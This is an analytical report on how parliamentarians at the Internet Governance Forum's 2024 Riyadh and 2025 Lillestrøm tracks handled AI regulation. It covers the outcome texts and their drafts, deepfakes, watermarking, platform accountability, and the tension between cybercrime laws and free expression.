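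The first was a resolution on how AI affects democracy, human rights and the rule of law, which member parliaments adopted at the IPU's assembly in Geneva in October 2024. The IPU, UNESCO and the IGF Secretariat had held three workshops for parliamentarians and staff between January and March to prepare for it. At the roundtable, Gjelsvik summarised it as a call for transparency, accountability and respect for human rights in AI development, and for action on AI-driven misinformation, gender-based violence and economic inequality. Martin Chungong, the IPU's Secretary-General, stressed in a video message that the resolution treats legislation as urgent and that members need digital skills to do the work (Internet Governance Forum, *How to navigate an era of digital transformation*, 2024).

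The second text, *Guidelines for AI in parliaments*, came out in December. It advises parliaments on using AI in their own work, for instance to transcribe debates or summarise documents, and covers human oversight, risk, security and staff training. A parliament can adopt the guidelines and pass AI laws independently of each other. The two are connected mainly because members who have seen a summarising tool misstate a bill can better judge what companies tell them about such tools.

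### The output document of 18 December

In the preamble, members say that AI is "too important not to regulate" and too important not to regulate well. This is almost exactly Google's wording. Skorokhodova had recited it on Tuesday as the company's motto, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had used it in the *Financial Times* in 2023. The organisers had sent members a draft before she spoke, so the phrase may have come from somewhere else or been added later. It commits nobody to much, since a legislator who wants a strict law now and a company that wants a lighter one later can both agree with it.

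In their most ambitious request, in paragraph 1, members ask parliaments to work with their governments towards consensus among UN member states on "an international governance framework for artificial intelligence". They had not gone that far in Kyoto. They do not say whether the framework would be a treaty, common standards or only the scientific panel and dialogue that governments had already promised in the Global Digital Compact.

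The discussions do not settle this either. Chungong had warned that divergent national rules could deepen existing divisions. Dansa Kourouma, the speaker of Guinea's parliament, feared that without help from rich countries, AI would become a "monster" that widens the gap between them and poor ones. Khan wanted a permanent forum of parliaments that would pass laws that "go hand in hand". Duaa Albalawi, who had led a delegation to the G20's youth summit, was more specific than the legislators. She passed on the summit's request for a single framework for auditing AI systems, national commissions to study AI's effects, and a fair transition for workers. The members' text did not include the single auditing framework.

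Members also ask parliaments to work on a minimum code of ethics for new technologies that all countries can use, based on human rights. IGF captions show that one member asked for this from the floor in the closing session, and the staff then printed the request in nearly the same words. The members do not explain what another code would add to the ethical standards for AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Countries might also find it hard to agree on a human rights basis, and a code acceptable to both Gjelsvik and a member from Qatar would probably have to be very short. The Qatari member had said on Tuesday that protecting data was only part of the matter, and that Gulf countries had a heritage to defend that might mean little to outsiders.

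Paragraph 2 returns to interoperable laws, which members had called for in Kyoto. Von Weizsäcker gave the best argument for them. If one small country passes a difficult rule, he said, a large company may switch off its service there, whereas countries with roughly similar rules can bargain together. Skorokhodova also wanted harmonised rules, because they make it easier for Google to launch products. Both can support the paragraph as written, but they would be more likely to disagree over how strict the common rules should be.

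Comments from the floor changed the text in several places. The preamble mentions the IPU's charter and covers the topics that the member from Argentina had found missing from the draft, including inequality at work. Paragraph 4 includes Abdel Nasser's proposal that the IGF gather all the training offers in one document. The call to pay young people for serving on advisory councils matches a demand Albalawi made. Another late suggestion, that parliaments share strategies and develop guidelines on digital legislation, appears in the version that the IGF and IPU published separately but not in the copy in the forum's summary report.

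The Riyadh text gives less guidance than the Kyoto text on what an AI law should contain. Members had named transparency, reliability, safety and human control in 2023, but in 2024 they wrote mainly about procedure: exchanging information about AI legislation, holding ministers to account for the Compact, training members and staff, and consulting companies and civil society. These steps are reasonable for parliaments that have not decided whether to legislate, but they would not help much with drafting a law.

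The members were stricter about follow-up. They asked for four things by a date or at a named meeting:

| Who should act | What members asked for | When |
|---|---|---|
| IPU | A report on what parliaments had done about the October resolution and the Guidelines | At the 2025 parliamentary track |
| IGF and IPU | A joint report on progress and obstacles under the whole text | At the June 2025 forum |
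| IPU | Presentation of the 2024 and 2025 results to the world conference of parliamentary speakers | 29–31 July 2025 |
| Parliaments | Active participation in the UN's review of the World Summit on the Information Society and in its AI for Good summit | July 2025 |

The joint report was to be based on submissions from parliaments, UN organisations and others, which the members could request but not require. The next forum was six months away, so even a parliament that wanted to contribute would have had little more than a hearing or a draft bill to report.

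### The host's declaration and its record on speech

Saudi Arabia announced the Riyadh Declaration on AI at the forum's opening. In its foreword to the forum's summary report, the host country described the declaration as a call for "inclusive, innovative, and impactful AI for all" and a roadmap for partnerships, with an emphasis on closing digital divides and on economic opportunity. The declaration was a government initiative, separate from the parliamentarians' text, which does not mention it. The Secretariat compiled another document, the Riyadh IGF Messages, from the results of more than 300 sessions across the forum.

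The foreword also needs to be read with some care, because it puts in-person attendance at 11,000 people from 170 countries, well above the Internet Governance Forum's own count of 7,343 people from 144 countries.

Saudi Arabia was a contentious choice for a meeting about an open internet, because its courts have given people very long sentences for online posts. In 2023 a court sentenced Muhammad al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over his activity on X and YouTube. Human Rights Watch and other organisations campaigned against the sentence. An appeal court overturned it in August 2024, but less than three months before the forum opened, al-Ghamdi was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

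No one brought up such cases in the roundtable, the youth dialogue or the session on training. Gjelsvik spoke in general terms about free speech and against internet shutdowns. Tobias Bacherle of the German Bundestag, who joined by video, criticised politicians in Europe who had wanted to ban Telegram because of demonstrations. Members spoke warmly of the host, and one said in the closing session that the Saudis had "shattered a few stereotypes". In their joint text, members promised to protect citizens' "rights and freedoms" but did not mention freedom of expression. Courtesy may explain the omission as well as pressure would, since the Shura Council had helped organise the track and several of its members were in the room.

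## Lillestrøm, June 2025, and after: AI within the debate on harmful and false content

Freedom of expression, which members had left out of the Riyadh text, was one of the main subjects in Lillestrøm on 23 and 24 June 2025. The organisers built the track around information integrity, meaning the accuracy and reliability of what people read and see, especially online. Members therefore discussed AI mostly as a tool for making fakes and as part of the systems used to select what people see on their screens. They said little about its use in hiring, credit or policing, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk.

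According to the IGF, close to 120 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from more than 30 countries attended. The Riyadh figure of over 90 was for parliamentarians only, so attendance may not have grown. The track had six sessions, down from nine.

Two regional meetings contributed to the parliamentary track in Lillestrøm. In Nigeria, West African members of parliament discussed AI regulation and issued a declaration with legislative proposals for the region. In Tanzania, more than 20 members spent several days on subjects that included AI governance and the balance between cybersecurity and free expression.

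### AI laws at different stages

At the opening, Andy Richardson of the IPU said that his organisation was reporting on 37 parliaments that had taken action on AI. He was counting committee inquiries and reports as well as bills, so the number that had passed a law was much smaller (captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentary Track Welcome & Introduction*, 2025).

Abdelouahab Yagoubi, an Algerian member who reports on AI for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Mediterranean, said that after the EU adopted its AI Act, his country introduced a proposal to regulate the use of AI, but he did not describe its contents. In the same session, captioned in the Internet Governance Forum's *Digital deceit* (2025), a Kenyan member objected to following foreign models when making law. He said the Americans and Europeans had developed data protection models that the rest of the world had to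 follow. He asked whether he could now say "Kenya first" or should copy what he saw at the IGF.

The two answers gave the Kenyan member little to put in a bill. Yagoubi wanted African countries to work out a common approach. Camille Grenier, head of the Forum on Information and Democracy, pointed to Latin America, where Brazil was debating AI regulation and Uruguay and the Dominican Republic were starting work.

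Rodrigo Goñi of Uruguay recommended a parliamentary committee on the future, in which companies, academics and internet associations have a permanent place rather than one-day invitations. This could help a parliament with few experts of its own. It would also give companies permanent access to the people who regulate them, the kind of influence Brando Benifei had warned about in Kyoto.

Benifei said the EU was trying to manage that problem through a code of practice, which experts, companies and civil society groups, some from outside Europe, were finishing. The code explains how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. In the Internet Governance Forum's *From dialogue to action* (2025), he said public institutions had difficulty checking these companies and needed their cooperation, but could not let them determine the result. He thought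 the draft was strong on risks to fundamental rights and democracy, though some people wanted more on copyright and transparency.

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties apply to all of them, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies.

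Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, said the US federal government was best placed to regulate AI but would not do so. Congress was then considering a bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. A week later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Although Bauer-Kahan was present, a Nigerian senator still wanted members of the US Congress to come and listen.

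### Deepfakes and watermarks

Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, said her team had found major deepfake campaigns in more than a third of the elections held in 2024, and at least 133 cases in all. The team counted only campaigns that received significant coverage in English, so it probably missed many. Press coverage also does not show whether a fake changed anyone's vote. Grenier said that platforms had told his organisation there was no real problem because the predicted "deepfake apocalypse" had not come. Platforms have an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but fakes can be common without deciding elections.

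Deepfakes can also cause trouble between countries. At the public roundtable, Marsha Caddle of Barbados said that just before she left for Norway, the prime minister's office had to warn people about a deepfake in which the prime minister appeared to announce a diplomatic position towards a major power. Such a fake could harm a small state even if none of its own voters believed it.

Grunde Almeland of Norway was more worried about the quantity of AI-generated material. He said an expert group on AI and elections had found that truth was becoming less relevant because AI produces so much material that confirms what people already believe. The group had also warned politicians not to exaggerate AI's effects, since fearmongering makes false information more powerful. Almeland's main remedy was independent journalism. In Norway, the state funds newspapers without controlling what they print,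 and the law stops owners from interfering with editors.

Some of the worst damage that members described did not require AI. People were making false claims of a genocide against white people long before AI could generate video from text. Ashley Sauls of South Africa said that these claims had influenced a decision by the US government. A British school then cancelled a rugby match against a South African school because parents were afraid.

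Bauer-Kahan put a lot of hope in watermarking, which attaches a mark or record to an image, video or sound file to show where it came from. According to the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *Safeguarding Democracy In The Digital Age* (2025), she said California had passed a law requiring watermarks before the technology was ready, because a legal requirement would create a market for it. She described this as a duty on platforms, but the 2024 law applies to developers of large generative AI systems. In October 2025, California added duties for platforms, starting in 2027, and for makers of cameras and phones, starting in 2028. It also postponed the start of the 2024 law from January to August 2026.

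Dominique Hazaël-Massieux of the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, gave some support to her argument. The consortium was studying several ways to show where content comes from, but its standards are voluntary, and he said companies adopt them only when they have a reason to.

A watermark shows where content came from, not whether it is true. Marjorie Buchser, a consultant for UNESCO, gave the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write a post saying they are at the IGF. The post is AI-generated but may be completely accurate. Almeland preferred a system that Norwegian media had worked on with the BBC and the *New York Times*, which shows who took a photo and where, and lets readers decide what to make of it. This seems the more realistic use, because watermarks can help an honest publisher prove that a picture is real, but someone who wants to deceive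 can use a tool that adds no mark.

### Making platforms answer

Anusha Rahman, a Pakistani senator and former technology minister, said that platforms chose which of her country's removal requests to follow. She said that a fake image of a female student could ruin the girl's life before the platform took it down, and that some girls had killed themselves. She blamed commercial interest, saying that every post brings in revenue.

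Grenier thought the platforms' indifference was part of the explanation. A former regulator in Tunisia had told him that platforms answer the phone in Europe but not in Tunisia, because the market there is too small to matter to them.

A representative of Google said YouTube had removed 8.6 million videos between January and March 2025, 55% of them before anyone had watched them, with AI doing much of the detection. The figures show how fast the system acts on what it catches, but not how much it misses or removes by mistake. A Lithuanian member, who chaired a committee on preventing suicide and violence, described both problems. She said YouTube kept blocking the committee's public sessions because its name included the word "suicide", then restoring them. She also said two people in Lithuania had recently died after harmful TikTok challenges.

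John Kiarie of Kenya wanted rich countries to accept responsibility too. He said Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, had scanned the irises of poor Kenyans in exchange for tokens and would never have done so at home. He feared that AI would condemn his people to "digital plantations", and asked whether the IGF could do for technology what treaties had done for nuclear weapons by 1957.

The comparison has limits. When the 1968 treaty restricting the spread of nuclear weapons was agreed, the states that already had the bomb wanted to stop others from getting it. The countries with the largest AI companies have no similar reason to restrain those companies. Caddle, who had worked on climate justice for years, thought climate was the closer parallel and warned against taking another three decades to agree on who is accountable. In the Worldcoin case, Kenya's own High Court had already ordered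 the project, in May 2025, to delete the biometric data it had collected.

Catherine Mumma, the Kenyan senator who had spoken in Riyadh, suggested starting with a code of ethics for technology companies. Anna Lührmann, a German member, asked whether a voluntary code would be enough. Mumma replied that, until companies changed, small countries should attach conditions to the licences they grant them. This works if a company needs the licence more than the country needs the service, and many countries would have to act together to be in that position.

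### How far the law may go

Governments can use the same powers against critics that they use against harassment. *Striking the balance* (2025), the Internet Governance Forum's programme note for a session on cybercrime, warned that laws on content, surveillance and platform liability could seriously endanger free expression. The warning applied to the work of several members, who had helped to write such laws.

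Rahman had steered Pakistan's 2016 cybercrime law through parliament. She said its 28 new offences gave women, children and other vulnerable people the protection online that they already had offline, and that fears for free expression had proved wrong. Her claim about free expression is hard to accept, because Pakistani authorities have used the law against journalists, and in January 2025 parliament added a penalty of up to three years in prison for spreading false information likely to cause fear or disorder.

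In the Internet Governance Forum's *Parliamentary exchange Enhancing digital policy practices* (2025), Raoul Manuel, a member of parliament from the Philippines, said that critics had warned about a provision in his country's 2012 cybercrime law and that the authorities later used it against journalists and even teachers. He asked for advice on amending it. Tsvetelina Penkova, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, replied that judges, not the government, should decide on legal action. That rule is sensible but not sufficient, since a court convicted the journalist Maria Ressa of libel under the Philippine law in 2020.

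Yogesh Bhattarai of Nepal said that platforms should be "regulated not controlled", and that parliament would not accept a bill that violated the constitution. In September 2025, without waiting for parliament to pass a bill, his government blocked 26 platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and X, because they had not registered with the authorities. At least 19 people died on the first day of the protests that followed, which were also about corruption. The government lifted the ban, and the prime minister, who belonged to Bhattarai's party, resigned.

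American legislators have the opposite difficulty. Bauer-Kahan explained that the US constitution prevents the government from silencing people or forcing them to speak. Courts had therefore delayed a Californian rule requiring political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. In August 2025 a federal judge also struck down California's law requiring platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

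Grenier's organisation had reviewed about 3,000 academic sources on false information and concluded that criminalising its spread directly threatens free expression. Buchser recommended regulating platforms' processes rather than judging each post. The EU's Digital Services Act partly takes this approach by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create.

This approach seems better than a new criminal offence, but it depends on a regulator that the government cannot direct. Buchser pointed out that most European countries have one and that other regions may not. Even in Europe, Bulgaria was struggling to enforce the EU's digital laws, according to Penkova, and Grenier said Portugal had yet to pass the national law that the Act requires.

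### The output document and its earlier draft

The IGF published the members' text as a separate document dated 24 June. In the preamble, members list "unregulated emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence" among the risks of the digital age, along with deepfakes, algorithmic bias and the energy AI systems consume. In paragraph 2, they ask parliaments to set standards for algorithmic accountability and support watermarking. They do not define algorithmic accountability, which could mean anything from explaining how a feed ranks posts to compensating people for discrimination.

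Members also ask platforms to give researchers "preferential access to data and processes from generative AI systems". Buchser had made a similar proposal that also included journalists. The members do not ask parliaments to require this access by law.

The forum's summary report contains a different text, also presented as the track's output. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Text in the summary report | Separate document of 24 June |
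|---|---|---|
| Accountability of platforms | "Co-regulatory, self-regulatory and voluntary mechanisms" alongside public policy | Strong accountability mechanisms, including "legislative mandates" |
| Origin of content | Transparency | Transparency, with watermarking as an example |
| Researchers' access to generative AI | Not mentioned | Requested from platforms |
| Environment | Not mentioned | AI's energy use, and digital policy in line with the Paris Agreement |
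| National differences | Not mentioned | Each parliament regulates according to its own legal, cultural and societal frameworks |
| What legal frameworks should do | Protect civic space and ensure transparency | Protect citizens and encourage innovation |

The summary report almost certainly contains the earlier text, even though it came out after the forum. It has none of the additions raised in the closing session, which the IGF captioned: the environment, people with disabilities, and Algeria's point about national differences. The separate document has all three. It also includes a call for more support for parliaments in the Global South, which broadens an Algerian request to help those in the southern and eastern Mediterranean. The staff probably pasted in the draft from the morning of 24 June by mistake, and the error remained in the designed edition, the Internet Governance Forum's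 *IGF 2025 Summary Report* (2025).

Readers who rely on the summary report would therefore think that members had favoured voluntary measures. The draft's wording resembles Buchser's advice to combine binding rules with voluntary commitments. Nobody in the closing session explained the change to "legislative mandates", but it fits the anger that Rahman and others had expressed. The change is smaller than it looks, because the final text says "including but not limited to" such mandates, which leaves room for voluntary measures.

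The clause on national differences could be more troublesome, because a government that jails its critics could cite it to defend its laws as a matter of culture. But members only "note" the point in the preamble, while in paragraph 2 they ask for legislation that respects international human rights principles, including freedom of expression. The clause is therefore best quoted together with paragraph 2.

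The final text does not repeat the members' Riyadh request for an international framework to govern AI. It refers only to closer international cooperation and "harmonized legal frameworks" among neighbouring parliaments. At the closing session, a Kenyan member had asked for strategies and frameworks leading to treaties, and complained that years of general talk had produced no specific instrument.

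### What happened to the Riyadh requests

Members probably did not receive either of the progress reports they had requested in Riyadh, one on the IPU's AI resolution and Guidelines and the other on the whole text. According to the programme (Internet Governance Forum, 2025), the fourth session was meant to build on the Riyadh results, but it became an open discussion in which nobody went through them. No one presented a report at the opening or closing session either. At the end, an Egyptian member attending their third IGF asked for a table showing what had already been done, which suggests that the organisers had not just supplied one.

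The IPU offered its monthly list of parliamentary action on AI. The list is useful to a member looking for a bill to study, but it does not show whether a parliament acted because of the resolution. In their new text, members asked the IPU, the IGF and others to publish "regular progress reports" on the resolution and the Guidelines but, unlike in Riyadh, set no date.

### From Geneva to New Delhi

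The fullest discussion of AI law at the Lillestrøm forum was due on 25 June, the day after the track ended. The IPU and the UN Development Programme had arranged a separate session on AI regulation, with examples from the European Parliament, Egypt and Uruguay.

Members had again asked the organisers to take their results to the world conference of parliamentary speakers, which met in Geneva that July. Speakers were a sensible audience because many influence which bills their parliaments debate and how many staff the committees have, but the request did not oblige them to respond.

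At the end of November, Malaysia's parliament hosted a conference in Kuala Lumpur on the role of parliaments in responsible AI. The IPU, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association co-organised it. The conference was devoted to AI, whereas legislators in Lillestrøm had also discussed child safety, cybercrime and elections.

The IGF's future depended on WSIS+20, the UN's review of the World Summit on the Information Society. In December 2025 the General Assembly concluded the review and made the IGF permanent, so the forum no longer needs a new mandate every ten years. Governments negotiated the result in New York, where a speaker for the African Union had hoped that parliamentarians would assist the diplomats. Permanence helps the parliamentary track in one practical way, because staff can plan further ahead and members can ask for a report at a later forum,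 knowing that the forum will take place.

Members had also encouraged parliaments to contribute to the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the latest in a series of meetings of governments and AI companies that began in Britain in 2023. Like the IGF, these summits produce non-binding commitments, but their attendees include heads of government and the chief executives of the companies that Rahman, Kiarie and Lührmann had complained about.
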